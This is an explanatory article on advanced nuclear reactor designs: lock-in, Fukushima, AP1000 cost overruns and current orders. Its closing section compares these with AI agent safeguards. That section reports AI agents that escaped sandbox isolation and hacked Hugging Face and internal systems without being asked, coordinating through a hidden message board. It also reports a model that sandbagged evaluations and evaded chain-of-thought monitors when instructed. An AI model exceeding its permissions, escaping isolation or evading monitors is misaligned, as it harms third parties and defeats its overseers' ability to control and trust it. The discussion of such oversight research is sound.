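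Much of the commercial case depended on the answer. General Atomics' estimate of the MHTGR's construction cost was already 54 percent higher per kilowatt than Westinghouse's estimate for the AP600, and a containment would have added to it. The Council's committee warned that a conventional containment might also interfere with the passive cooling. If the NRC accepted the plant without one and shrank the emergency zone to the site boundary, utilities would have far more places to build it. The committee was not convinced, which was one reason it rated the MHTGR low. Only years of fuel tests could settle the question, and a sponsor would have to pay for them before knowing whether the NRC would allow the plant to be built without a containment.

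PRISM avoided most of this argument. By 1990 its design included a steel containment dome, 25 to 38 mm thick, above the reactor.

### Ten designs compared

The Council's committee compared ten designs on safety, cost, suitability for the American market, fuel cycle, security, development risk and ease of licensing. It made an overall judgement instead of adding up scores. The costs below are in 1988 or 1989 dollars and exclude interest during construction. The CANDU 3 uses heavy water, and SIR was a PWR with its steam generators inside the reactor vessel.

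| Design | Vendor's cost per kW | EPRI's cost per kW | US market potential | Full-size plant needed before certification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABWR, APWR-1300, System 80+ (large evolutionary LWRs) | $940 to $1,350 | $1,300 | Highest | No |
| AP600, SBWR | $1,200 to $1,500 | $1,475 | Highest | No |
| CANDU 3 | $1,713 | Not given | Next highest | Probably not |
| SIR | Under $1,475 | Not given | Low | Probably |
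| PIUS | $1,400 | Not given | Low | Probably |
| MHTGR | $2,000 | $1,725 | Low | Probably |
| PRISM | $1,000 to $1,375 | $1,725 | Only in the long term | Probably |

Safety did not affect the ranking, although supporters of PIUS and the MHTGR considered it decisive. The committee thought all the designs could meet or come close to the utilities' targets, and it had no sound basis for comparing them further.

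ABB expected PIUS to cost only slightly more than the AP600, so price does not explain its low rating. The committee described it as a preliminary design with "no relevant experience" and said that experience with other LWRs did not count. Weinberg's group had considered its similarity to the PWR an advantage. Both views had some merit, since PIUS used ordinary PWR fuel but no other plant had density locks. The committee wanted at least a large experiment that combined a real chain reaction with the flow of water. ABB's test loop was heated electrically and had no chain reaction.

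Cost counted heavily against the MHTGR, though the estimates were rough. EPRI gave its figures an uncertainty of −30 to +80 percent, so its $1,725 estimate covered a range of about $1,200 to $3,100, and its $1,475 estimate a range of about $1,000 to $2,700. A later study for the Department of Energy claimed that a revised MHTGR with larger modules could compete with the AP600, but the committee did not analyse that study. The committee trusted EPRI's figures more than the vendors'. EPRI might have favoured the passive LWRs because it was sponsoring them, but it estimated that they would cost more than the large evolutionary plants, and its estimate for the MHTGR was lower than General Atomics' own.

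Several of the criteria rewarded experience, which a new reactor cannot have until somebody builds it. The committee acknowledged in a footnote that its conclusions might lock the United States into LWRs for more than 20 years, and said this was no reason to stop research on competitors. It still recommended a low priority for federal spending on PIUS, SIR and the MHTGR. It gave liquid-metal reactors such as PRISM the highest priority for long-term development because they could breed new fuel if uranium became scarce.

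### How the money ended

Congress did not follow that ranking. In February 1993 President Clinton told Congress that the country no longer needed federal research on nuclear power. In 1994 Congress ended the programme that paid for PRISM, and the EBR-II test reactor shut down that September. Opponents objected to the cost and to the use of plutonium. Uranium was also cheap, so there was little demand for a reactor whose special advantage was breeding fuel.

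The MHTGR first lost its military partner, a reactor for making tritium. The vendors' association had estimated that developing a commercial MHTGR would cost about $1 billion, and that the tritium reactor would save $400 million to $700 million of this. The end of the Cold War reduced the need for tritium, and the department shelved the tritium reactor in 1992. General Atomics then worked on a larger module in which hot helium would drive a turbine directly, but Congress stopped funding it in 1995. PRISM had lost its funding a year earlier, although the committee had ranked it first for long-term development and the gas-cooled design low, so technical merit doesn't explain the order in which the programmes ended.

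The passive light-water plants needed much less money. The $100 million in federal contracts for the AP600 and SBWR was about a tenth of what the commercial MHTGR still required.

No government paid for the PIUS prototype that Weinberg's group had recommended, and ABB stopped work on the design in the 1990s. PIUS had no home market, because Sweden had decided after a 1980 referendum to build no more reactors and to close its existing ones by 2010. ABB had also acquired Combustion Engineering, the American vendor of the System 80+. This large conventional PWR was based on plants already running in Arizona, with two more planned in South Korea, so ABB could try to sell it without building a prototype. ABB therefore had little reason to finance PIUS by itself, though only the company's own papers would show how much the System 80+ mattered in its decision.

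### Lock-in, or an inferior product?

The economist Robin Cowan offered a broader explanation in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990). He argued that LWRs dominated the market, although many considered them inferior, largely because they were adopted early and developed heavily. His theory starts from increasing returns, meaning that a technology improves as more people use it. An early lead therefore attracts buyers, whose purchases extend the lead. A better technology that arrives late may never catch up.

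A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that every doubling of the number of plants makes the next one 10 percent cheaper. The cost of plant number *n* is then

C(*n*) = C(1) × 0.9^(log₂ *n*)

The cost has fallen to 44 percent of the first plant's by the 212th plant, the number of LWRs Weinberg's group counted in 1984. Suppose a rival would be 20 percent cheaper at equal experience. If the first LWR cost 100 and the latest costs 44, the rival's first plant would cost 80. The rival would not match the latest LWR's cost until about its 49th plant, and somebody would have to pay the difference until then.

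In the United States, building more plants did not make the next one cheaper. Construction costs rose steeply between the early units and those due in the 1980s. The industry did accumulate other kinds of experience, and the National Research Council listed trained staff, suppliers, operating data and a body of regulation that dealt almost entirely with LWRs. This experience could plausibly have locked in LWRs, but their advantage would have been more in certainty than in price.

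The early history gives Cowan some support. *Moving Advanced Nuclear Energy Systems to Global Deployment* (Ferguson, 2015) describes a 1977 study by the research institute RAND. RAND's analysts counted more than five promising routes to commercial nuclear power in the early 1950s, and only the LWR was healthy 20 years later. Critics told them that the government had dropped the gas-cooled reactor too early. The Navy's submarine programme had given the LWR a head start. GE and Westinghouse then sold LWRs at fixed prices and lost an estimated $1 billion or more, which in effect paid for experience that helped the whole industry. Nobody was prepared to lose that much on PIUS.

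But the LWR had earned part of its lead. Rickover's Navy also built two sodium-cooled reactors, and he disliked them because they were hard to operate and because sodium reacts with air and water. Later plants that used gas or sodium had trouble as well:

- At Fort St. Vrain, workers who had shut down the reactor to repair stuck control rods found cracks in the steam pipework, and the owner never restarted it.
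- The German THTR, a gas-cooled reactor fuelled with graphite balls, suffered from friction between the balls. It closed in 1989 after its owners failed to get more government support.
- Superphénix, a 1,200 MW sodium-cooled plant in France, ran little after a sodium leak in 1987.

A buyer in 1990 could reasonably have concluded from this record that the alternatives were expensive and unproven. Lock-in theorists can answer that early LWRs also had faults, which the industry fixed because it kept building LWRs. The record is also weaker evidence about the small modules than it seems, because most of these plants differed from the modules in size and design.

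Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* accepts Cowan's account and adds that, in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors had seemed likely to dominate. A Korean article, *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety*, goes further, arguing that dependence on the LWR kept engineers from developing a safer reactor. That claim is too strong, since engineers in Sweden and the United States developed several safer designs in considerable detail, although none was built.

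The best evidence on how much lock-in mattered is that American utilities ordered no reactors of any kind in the 1980s or 1990s. Cowan's theory is about which technology wins sales, and it doesn't explain why there were none. Nobody ordered even the AP600, which had proven fuel, the utilities' support, federal money and eventually an NRC certificate. An American utility would therefore probably not have bought an MHTGR or a PRISM in those years even without lock-in. Lock-in better explains why light-water designs were certified first and so were ready when utilities became interested again.

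Japan did order reactors in this period and chose GE's ABWR. Lock-in could explain that choice, but so could the ABWR being the better purchase. Telling these explanations apart would require building enough alternative plants to see whether their costs and reliability approached those of LWRs. China has since built one modular gas-cooled plant, which began commercial operation in December 2023, but one plant is not enough to show whether later ones would cost less.

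### The return of gas and sodium

RAND analysts predicted in 1977 that neither utilities nor manufacturers would commit to an expensive new system without a demonstration at nearly full scale, and that governments would have to subsidise new reactors for longer than they had subsidised the LWR. Congress tried this for gas-cooled reactors in 2005 by telling the Department of Energy to develop a prototype that would supply both electricity and industrial heat. According to Samanta and colleagues, the department decided in 2011 not to proceed to detailed design.

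The department tried again in October 2020. It chose two companies, X-energy and TerraPower, and offered to pay up to half the cost of a full-size first plant for each, about $1.2 billion for X-energy and $2 billion for TerraPower. Weinberg's group had wanted much the same arrangement for PIUS, at $500 million.

X-energy's Xe-100 is a helium-cooled reactor with coated fuel particles in graphite balls. It produces 200 MW of heat and 80 MW of electricity. According to Samanta and colleagues, 200 MW of heat was also about the limit in the 1980s for a passively cooled module with a simple cylindrical core. The MHTGR's designers judged that size uncompetitive and changed to a ring-shaped core to raise the power. X-energy has gone back to the smaller module and hopes to recover the cost by making many identical ones.

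Natrium, which TerraPower developed with GE Hitachi, descends partly from PRISM. It is a pool-type sodium-cooled reactor with metal fuel, and it produces 345 MW of electricity, more than twice as much as a 1989 PRISM module. Tanks of molten salt store heat, so the plant can deliver 500 MW for several hours when demand is high.

The NRC also now accepts in principle what it calls functional containment, in which several barriers, including the fuel coatings, together limit the release of radioactivity. Designers still have to prove that the barriers work, but they no longer have to first justify not having a conventional containment building.

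| | Xe-100 | Natrium |
|---|---|---|
| First site | Dow's chemical works at Seadrift, Texas | Kemmerer, Wyoming, near a coal plant |
| Size | Four modules, 320 MW | One reactor, 345 MW |
| First customer | Dow, for steam and electricity | PacifiCorp, a utility |
| Technology companies involved | Amazon | Meta, Nvidia |
| Construction permit | Applied in March 2025; NRC scheduled an 18-month review from May 2025 | Applied in March 2024; granted in early 2026 |
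| Planned start | Early 2030s | About 2030 or 2031 |

Data centre owners are now the kind of customer that PIUS, the MHTGR and PRISM lacked. They need a lot of electricity around the clock and have been willing to invest before a first plant exists. In October 2024 Amazon led a $500 million investment in X-energy and announced a goal of 5,000 MW of Xe-100s by 2039, starting in Washington State. Nvidia's investment arm joined a $650 million investment in TerraPower in June 2025. In January 2026 Meta agreed to support two more Natrium plants, with rights to the output of up to six others. Much of this is still an option to buy, and the companies can reconsider if the first plants are late or expensive.

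Both reactors need uranium enriched well beyond the level used in LWRs, and in 2022 the only commercial supplier was Russian. After Russia invaded Ukraine, TerraPower postponed Natrium's original 2028 start by at least two years for lack of fuel. In late 2026 neither design had produced any electricity, and each still needed an NRC operating licence as well as its construction permit.

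## What the vendors took over, and what was built

The first three designs in this table came from the search for an inherently safe reactor. The last two are light-water plants with passive cooling. Westinghouse enlarged one from the AP600, and GE enlarged the other from the SBWR.

| | PIUS | MHTGR | PRISM | AP1000 | ESBWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling without AC power | Yes, by pool water | Yes, through the vessel wall to air | Yes, through the vessel wall to air | Yes, by stored water and air | Yes, by stored water |
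| Shutdown without control rods | Boron flows in from the pool | Rising temperature cuts the power | Power falls to about 10%; rods still needed later | Borated water, once valves open | Borated water, once valves open |
| Grace period | A week or more | No fixed limit | No fixed limit once the rods are in | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Can the core melt? | If the pool drains | Graphite stays solid, but fuel coatings can fail | If the sodium boils | Yes | Yes |
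| Resistance to sabotage | A main aim of the design | Weinberg's group had doubts | About 20 hours if every air duct is blocked | Strong outer building; batteries needed after a pipe break | Walled-off batteries, needed after a pipe break |
| Valves that must move | None to stop or cool the core | None for cooling | None for cooling | A few if pipes are intact, many after a break | One per condenser if pipes are intact, many after a break |
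| Size of one unit | 640 MW | 134 MW | 155 MW | 1,100 MW | 1,500 MW |

Both light-water plants can still cool their cores after losing the grid and every diesel generator, which was the central demand of the 1980s. They can also do so without operators, another demand of that decade, but only for three days.

By their own calculations, the vendors made a core melt much less likely, but they did not try to rule it out. They added ways to hold the molten fuel if one happened. Both plants shut down with ordinary control rods and keep borated water in reserve. Forsberg's rule against moving parts in safety systems would have excluded both designs. Neither vendor promised a week of safety after sabotage, which ABB had promised for PIUS.

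The vendors also gave up small size, which reduced the margin of passive cooling. The AP1000 depends more on the water in its roof tank than the smaller AP600 did, while an MHTGR module needs no emergency water.

### Did they meet Weinberg's aim?

In an American Nuclear Society article, Will Davis credits Weinberg's group with seeing that the public would want a plant its operators could safely walk away from. He thinks they were mistaken to look for it in new or sidelined designs. In his account, they did not foresee that vendors could add passive cooling to a conventional pressurized water reactor and still use decades of experience with the rest of the plant, so there was "no need for a radical departure".

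This is a little unfair to Weinberg's group, who had described a simple light-water reactor with a dedicated system for removing decay heat and complained that nobody would sponsor it. But Davis is right about the main point, because the group put PIUS first and the industry ended the dependence on AC power without PIUS.

The case against Davis is that passive cooling is a weaker property than inherent safety, as the IAEA defines the two. An AP1000 still contains the hazard, and depends on instruments, batteries and valves to control it after a pipe break. An engineer can show that these will very probably work, and the calculated core damage frequency is low, at 2.4 in 10 million. But Freeman, the Tennessee Valley Authority director who advised Weinberg's group, had warned that a lower number would not persuade people who distrusted such calculations.

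How much the distinction matters in practice depends on failures that nobody has listed. PIUS had the advantage against these, because many different faults would upset its pressure balance and let in the same borated water. But nobody tried to build PIUS. Engineers and regulators found the error about the AP1000's gutter because they were working through a real licence application, and a PIUS project might well have turned up errors too. Davis's claim holds for the loss of power and for the first three days, but not for the larger hope that a reactor's safety would be obvious enough to make detailed regulation unnecessary. The NRC spent years on the AP1000 and created a new category of rules for its backup equipment.

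### Fukushima

Fukushima Daiichi lacked the property that the vendors did adopt. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Japanese plant off from the grid. Units 1, 2 and 3, boiling-water reactors from the 1970s, shut down automatically, and their diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded most of the generators, much of the switchgear and many of the batteries.

Unit 1 lost its cooling almost at once because its isolation condensers were shut off. Pumps driven by reactor steam ran for about a day and a half at Unit 3 and nearly three days at Unit 2. All three cores melted. One air-cooled diesel generator survived at Unit 6, and the staff used it to keep Units 5 and 6 safe.

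Unit 2 needed very little water by the time it lost its pump. It produced 2,381 MW of heat at full power, so three days after shutdown its decay heat was about 8 MW. Boiling off about 3 litres of water a second would have removed that heat. A fire engine can easily deliver this much water, but not against the pressure inside a reactor. The operators first had to lower the pressure by opening relief valves, which needed electricity, so they wired up car batteries.

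An AP1000 that lost power in this way would have opened the valves to its passive heat exchanger automatically, and nobody would have had to find a battery or make a decision for three days. That is a large advantage over the Fukushima reactors, but the AP1000 might still have run into trouble. Grid power did not return to the site for more than a week, so people would have had to pump water to the roof tank in the middle of a disaster area. The week of unattended cooling that ABB wanted for PIUS would have lasted for most of that time. The shaking under Unit 2 also reached about 0.56 g, well above the 0.3 g maximum that the AP1000's designers assumed. Plants can often withstand more shaking than they were designed for, but an AP1000 at Fukushima would have been outside the conditions that its licence covers.

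### Why the AP600 became the AP1000

The NRC had certified the AP600 by the end of 1999, but the design had no buyer. *New Designs for the Nuclear Renaissance* (Marcus and Levin, 2002) noted that American utilities had not ordered any of the three advanced designs the NRC had certified by then, and named cost as the highest barrier. Opening electricity markets to competition had made existing reactors more valuable, but keeping an old plant running was far cheaper than building a new one.

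In the 1980s utilities asked for 600 MW plants because a small plant was easier to finance and better suited to slow growth in demand. By 2000 a new reactor had to compete with gas plants on the price of its electricity, and a small reactor had to recover the cost of a containment, a control room and a licence from fewer kilowatt-hours. Davis writes that the AP600 was too small to attract American utilities.

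Westinghouse therefore spread those costs over more output. In an article from the early 2000s, Nuclear Engineering International gave a construction cost of $1,100 to $1,200 per kilowatt for the third AP1000 in a series. For a 1,000 MW plant, that is about $1.15 billion. EPRI's earlier estimate of $1,475 per kilowatt for a 600 MW passive plant comes to about $885 million. Ignoring inflation, the larger plant would cost about 30 percent more to build and produce two-thirds more electricity.

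In 1989, Taylor and colleagues doubted that passive plants much above 600 MW would be practical or economic. Westinghouse avoided part of the problem by making the AP1000's nuclear buildings taller, so they covered no more ground than the AP600's. Taylor and colleagues were wrong about the engineering, but their doubt about the economics is harder to settle, because the AP1000 cost far more than planned and nobody built an AP600 for comparison.

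The low price depended on a short schedule. Westinghouse promised 36 months from first concrete to fuel loading. Crews would assemble more than 300 modules while other work went on at the site, and would have less to install because the plant had fewer parts. The Japanese builder Obayashi reviewed the schedule and found 36 months more than adequate in Japan. But it used Westinghouse's drawings and quantities, so its review could not show whether those were complete.

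### Nine years instead of three

Chinese companies started the first four AP1000s, two at Sanmen in Zhejiang province and two at Haiyang in Shandong. American utilities once proposed 14 units at seven sites, according to the Vogtle Monitoring Group's *Reasonableness and Prudence Report* (2023), written for Georgia's utility regulator. They began building four, two at Vogtle in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina.

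| Unit | First concrete | Fuel loading began | Months between | Commercial operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanmen 1 | April 2009 | April 2018 | 108 | September 2018 |
| Haiyang 1 | September 2009 | June 2018 | 105 | October 2018 |
| Sanmen 2 | December 2009 | July 2018 | 103 | November 2018 |
| Haiyang 2 | June 2010 | August 2018 | 98 | January 2019 |
| Vogtle 3 | March 2013 | October 2022 | 115 | July 2023 |
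| Vogtle 4 | November 2013 | August 2023 | 117 | April 2024 |
| V.C. Summer 2 and 3 | March and November 2013 | Owners cancelled both in July 2017 | – | – |

Every finished unit took about three times as long as Westinghouse had promised. According to *Monitor*, an Associated Press report, Vogtle 3 was due to open on 1 April 2016. It opened more than seven years late.

Westinghouse had agreed to build Vogtle for a largely fixed price. Losses there and at V.C. Summer drove it into bankruptcy in March 2017, and Southern Nuclear, a sister company of Georgia Power, took over the Vogtle site. The new budget was $17.1 billion without financing. The Vogtle Monitoring Group put this at roughly 50 percent above the cost under Westinghouse's management, which implies an earlier figure of about $11.4 billion. The cost then grew by roughly another $4 billion, to $21 billion, or about $9,500 per kilowatt.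 That is five or six times what Westinghouse had advertised, even after adjusting for inflation. News reports usually put the total with financing at around $35 billion.

The monitors also compared Vogtle with a gas plant and found that gas would have been much cheaper over the life of the project. Georgia Power had justified continuing by comparing only the remaining cost of Vogtle with the full cost of a new gas plant.

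The owners of V.C. Summer had spent about $9 billion when they abandoned the project. Reliable final costs for the four Chinese units are hard to find, so only their delays can be compared with those of the American units.

In the 1980s the utilities insisted on a design that needed no prototype, but in effect they paid for one at Vogtle. Weinberg's group had estimated that the PIUS prototype would cost $5,000 per kilowatt, or about $12,500 in late-2010s dollars. That is more per kilowatt than Vogtle cost, but the prototype would have been only 100 MW, so the estimate comes to little more than $1 billion in the same dollars, though it too would surely have gone over budget.

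### Causes in the design, and causes on the site

In *Root cause of Vogtle and VC Summer delays*, Rod Adams, a nuclear advocate and former submarine engineer, blames a design change that new regulation forced on both American projects midway through. He regards it as a one-time event that later customers can avoid. Westinghouse did redesign the shield building after the NRC adopted a rule on aircraft impacts in 2009. That building supports the roof tank and guides the cooling air, so passive cooling made the change more complicated than it would have been for a simple outer wall.

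But the Chinese units used the older version of the design, which the NRC had certified in 2006, and they were almost as slow. A major cause at Sanmen was the main coolant pumps, a sealed type that nobody had used at that size in a power reactor. Tests exposed faults, and the manufacturer had to modify and retest the pumps. They run during normal operation and play no part in passive cooling once they have stopped.

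Westinghouse had also started to build before it finished the detailed design. In 2026, one of its executives said the design was complete, with more than 90,000 drawings, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Westinghouse already has full documentation package for AP1000 construction*. He added the company had worked through about half of the lessons from the American and Chinese projects.

The rest of the trouble at Vogtle came from suppliers and from the site itself. A factory in Louisiana delivered modules and parts of the shield building late, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. The newspaper also reported later testimony by the state's construction monitor, William Jacobs, and a colleague that productivity was low and had hardly changed despite attempts to improve it. *Vogtle Monitors*, in the trade magazine ENR, lists impossible schedules, widespread equipment problems during testing,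 and unauthorised test methods that damaged finished systems.

The Vogtle Monitoring Group is most critical of management after the bankruptcy. By mid-2018 it had concluded that the official opening dates of November 2021 and November 2022 were unachievable, and it suggested March 2023 and March 2024, which proved nearly right. The group says Southern Nuclear overstated its progress by deferring planned work to report starting the next milestone. The company attributed at most four months of the delay to COVID-19.

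The late modules are hard to blame on the design or its execution alone. A poorly run factory delayed them, but the project depended on that factory only because Westinghouse had chosen to build in modules, which was supposed to save time.

A comparison with the EPR, a large French PWR with powered emergency cooling, suggests that passive cooling did not cause most of the delay. The first EPRs in Finland and France each took about 17 years to build. Taishan 1, the first in China, took nine, about as long as Sanmen 1. Western builders who had not finished a reactor in decades overran badly with either kind of plant, and Chinese builders did better with both. But passive cooling did not produce the cheap, quick plant that EPRI had chosen it for, because any savings on valves and cable were tiny beside the cost of several extra years of work.

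### About 2 percent of the world's reactors

Eight large reactors that rely on passive systems for all their emergency cooling were running in late 2026. Six are the AP1000s at Sanmen, Haiyang and Vogtle. The other two are the first Guohe Ones, a Chinese design that was developed from the AP1000 but is larger, producing about 1,400 MW. These two joined the grid in November 2024 and September 2025, according to Free Times' *Laiyang Nuclear Plant Begins Site Levelling for First Two Guohe One Units* (2026).

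The world has about 410 to 440 operating power reactors, depending on whether one counts Japanese units that have not restarted. The eight are just under 2 percent of either total, and China's modular gas-cooled plant would make nine. Linglong One, a small passive PWR on the island of Hainan, was close to starting but had not sustained a chain reaction as of 20 May 2026, according to OKDiario's *China switched on a mini nuclear reactor only 14 meters tall* (2026).

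China has the largest share. Global Times' *Phase III of Haiyang Nuclear Power Complex starts construction* reports 64 operating reactors there, and six of them, or 9 percent, are AP1000s or Guohe Ones. More than 30 years after EPRI published its requirements, almost all the world's nuclear electricity still comes from plants that need pumps in an emergency.

### Orders up to late 2026

Westinghouse (2026) counted 14 more AP1000s under construction at the end of October. A year earlier, an executive had told Interfax-Ukraine that all 14 then under construction were in China. Chinese builders, who call their version the CAP1000, seem to be getting faster. Nuclear News' *China greenlights four additional AP1000 reactors* (2022) reports that China approved two more units each at Sanmen and Haiyang. The new Haiyang pair should open in 2027, according to *Китай строит крупнейшую в мире АЭС с пассивными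 системами безопасности* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. That would be about five years after approval, whereas the first units took nine years from first concrete. Work on Haiyang 5 began on 31 October 2026.

The Guohe One is spreading more slowly. In July 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, approved two for Laiyang, where the owner plans six with a total capacity of 9,260 MW. The owner has budgeted 128.3 billion yuan ($18 billion) for the six, or less than $2,000 per kilowatt. Vogtle's actual cost per kilowatt was almost five times as much.

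In the United States, the federal government has become the main promoter of the AP1000. In October 2025 it announced an agreement with Westinghouse and its owners, Cameco and Brookfield, to support at least $80 billion of new reactors. The government was to arrange financing and help with permits, and in return could receive a share of Westinghouse's future profits. Robotics Press' *Westinghouse Nuclear*, a company profile, also reports a target of ten AP1000s under construction by 2030, but could not confirm that the agreement had led to binding contracts.

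In June 2026, Westinghouse announced that the federal government had conditionally committed to lend $17.5 billion for reactor parts that take years to make. The loan would cover parts for up to ten reactors. Seven possible partners had signed letters of intent, which do not oblige them to build anything. The NRC was also reviewing Fermi America's plan for four AP1000s in Texas.

Poland is the furthest along in Europe with the AP1000. The Vanguard USA's *Westinghouse places conditional AP1000 orders in Poland* reports that the state company PEJ ordered the first long-lead parts in October 2026, though it had not signed the main construction contract. PEJ expects to pour concrete in late 2028 and to open its three reactors in 2036, 2037 and 2038. That allows more than seven years for the first unit, over twice Westinghouse's old figure. Ukraine has a memorandum for nine AP1000s, and Slovakia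 is paying for part of a study of one.

Even in China, the passive plants face a more popular competitor. The Hualong One is a PWR that keeps powered emergency pumps and adds passive cooling as a backup. Yicai Global's *China Approves Eight New Nuclear Reactors Worth USD24 Billion* counts ten in commercial operation and 37 more approved or under construction. Six of the eight reactors that the State Council approved in July 2026 were Hualong Ones, according to World Nuclear News' *China approves construction of eight more reactors*. World Nuclear News' *Ten new reactors approved in China* reports that the owner of Sanmen, the site of the first AP1000, has chosen the Hualong One for the plant's fifth and sixth units. Chinese developers own the Hualong One design and have built it many times, so the choice may have little to do with safety. Still, the most widely ordered new reactor in China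 takes even less from the 1980s designs than the AP1000 does.

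## Safety features added to AI agents, and the proposal for non-agentic AI

Much like the light-water vendors, most companies that build AI agents have kept their product and added safeguards to it. An agent usually combines a large language model, a neural network that has learned to continue text, with software that lets it use tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers train the model first on human writing and then by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. They then add further training against misuse, programs that screen inputs and outputs, monitors that check the model's reasoning, barriers between the agent and the internet, and outside reviews.

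In the summer of 2026 agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got past several of these safeguards at once.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI ran tests with reduced safeguards to measure how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had asked them to do this. Most of the activity came from an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's released models.

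CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment, meaning that the models did not pursue what their developers intended, as a failure of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had also overlooked or failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments.

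### Training a model to stay within its task

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and to stop when a job would require access that nobody has granted. This safeguard is part of the model, so it is present wherever the model is used. It works only if behavior learned on training tasks carries over to new tasks, and developers cannot list all of those in advance.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, eight days after publishing its report on the break-in. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. In the simulation, Astra drew about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. That is an improvement if the flags are reliable, but the ratio doesn't show how often either model misbehaved. If customers also give the new agents twice as much work,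 the number of incidents stays the same. Weinberg's group had reasoned the same way about core melts.

If a later model did worse in such a test, the company would know before any customer used it. But this knowledge would protect customers only if managers were willing to delay or cancel the release.

### Classifiers, and whether anyone has switched them on

A classifier is a separate model that estimates whether a request is harmful before the agent reads it, or whether an answer or action is harmful before it takes effect. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system blocks the action or refers it to a person.

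The threshold is hard to set because harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. In ten million actions, it would catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones but also raise about 10,000 false alarms. A developer can reduce the false alarms by raising the threshold, but then more harmful actions get through.

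A classifier also works only if it is running. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the system-level guardrails it uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI built those guardrails and made this judgement in hindsight. If it is right, customers had better protection than OpenAI's own research network, where the newest and least tested models run first. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to every internal and external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes a significant amount of computing.

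### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models work through a problem in writing before they act, and another model can read this "chain of thought" for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's plan after the break-in relies on such monitoring for more oversight of its agents. The method works only if the model writes down what it is doing.

Astra is harder to monitor in this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being caught. It also sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed, which Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes as simulated. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely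 limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

These tests measured ability more than inclination, since Astra was following instructions to evade. But they cast some doubt on the encouraging result from the Codex tasks. If the flags in that simulation came partly from reading the chain of thought, misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detected could explain some of the drop. OpenAI similarly wrote that it needs ways to audit alignment that do not depend on the chain of thought.

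### Isolation, and the people outside

Isolation means running an agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no access to the internet or other people's systems. It works only if the agent can't find a flaw in the surrounding software. The Hugging Face incident shows what can happen when there is such a flaw.

Sandboxing gets harder as models improve. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The models that most need a sandbox are therefore also the most likely to escape it. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI adopted stricter isolation, encrypted their saved copies, and required an alignment evaluation before staff could use them internally. Axios' *"Welcome to the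 AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that only a small group of trusted testers would get the most powerful cyber functions.

Outside evaluators can find things that a company has missed or would prefer not to publish, but the company decides what they may see. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the break-in. Their report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's own is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside report focuses on how the agents used a secret messaging board to carry out the attack together. But OpenAI limited the review to events from 7 to 13 July. The behaviour had emerged in May, so the review left out most of the period in which the company could have prevented the attack.

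### A predictor instead of an agent

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of the neural networks behind these systems, thinks developers should question whether to build such agents at all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces the danger to how developers train agents. A model that imitates human writing may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching goals, and a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and gains resources. Developers also cannot specify a goal precisely enough to exclude every harmful way of meeting it.

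The proposed non-agentic alternative is a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. In this proposal, agency is a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, the range of actions open to it, and how strongly it pursues goals. A Scientist AI would have as much intelligence as possible and very little of the other two.

It would have two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. In principle, the answer comes from an average over all the theories:

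P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Each theory's weight, the last term, depends on how plausible it was at the start and how well it predicts the data.

For example, suppose that a drug harms 1 patient in 100 under one theory and 1 in 10 under another, and both theories seem equally likely at first. Twenty patients then take the drug without harm. The probability of that result is 0.99²⁰, or 0.82, under the first theory and 0.9²⁰, or 0.12, under the second. The theories' weights become 87 and 13 percent, and the predicted risk to the next patient is 0.87 × 1 percent plus 0.13 × 10 percent, or about 2.2 percent. A system that used only the more likely theory would predict 1 percent. The average is more cautious because it still includes the more dangerous theory.

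Bengio and colleagues proposed three uses:

- Human scientists could use it to speed up research, for example in medicine.
- It could act as a guardrail on agents. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms, and the system would block the action if the risk was too high.
- Researchers could use it to help design even more intelligent AI safely, a task the authors consider particularly dangerous to give to agents.

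### Keeping goals out of the training

An ordinary language model also begins as a predictor of text, so a Scientist AI needs a way to avoid picking up goals as it learns. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to do this.

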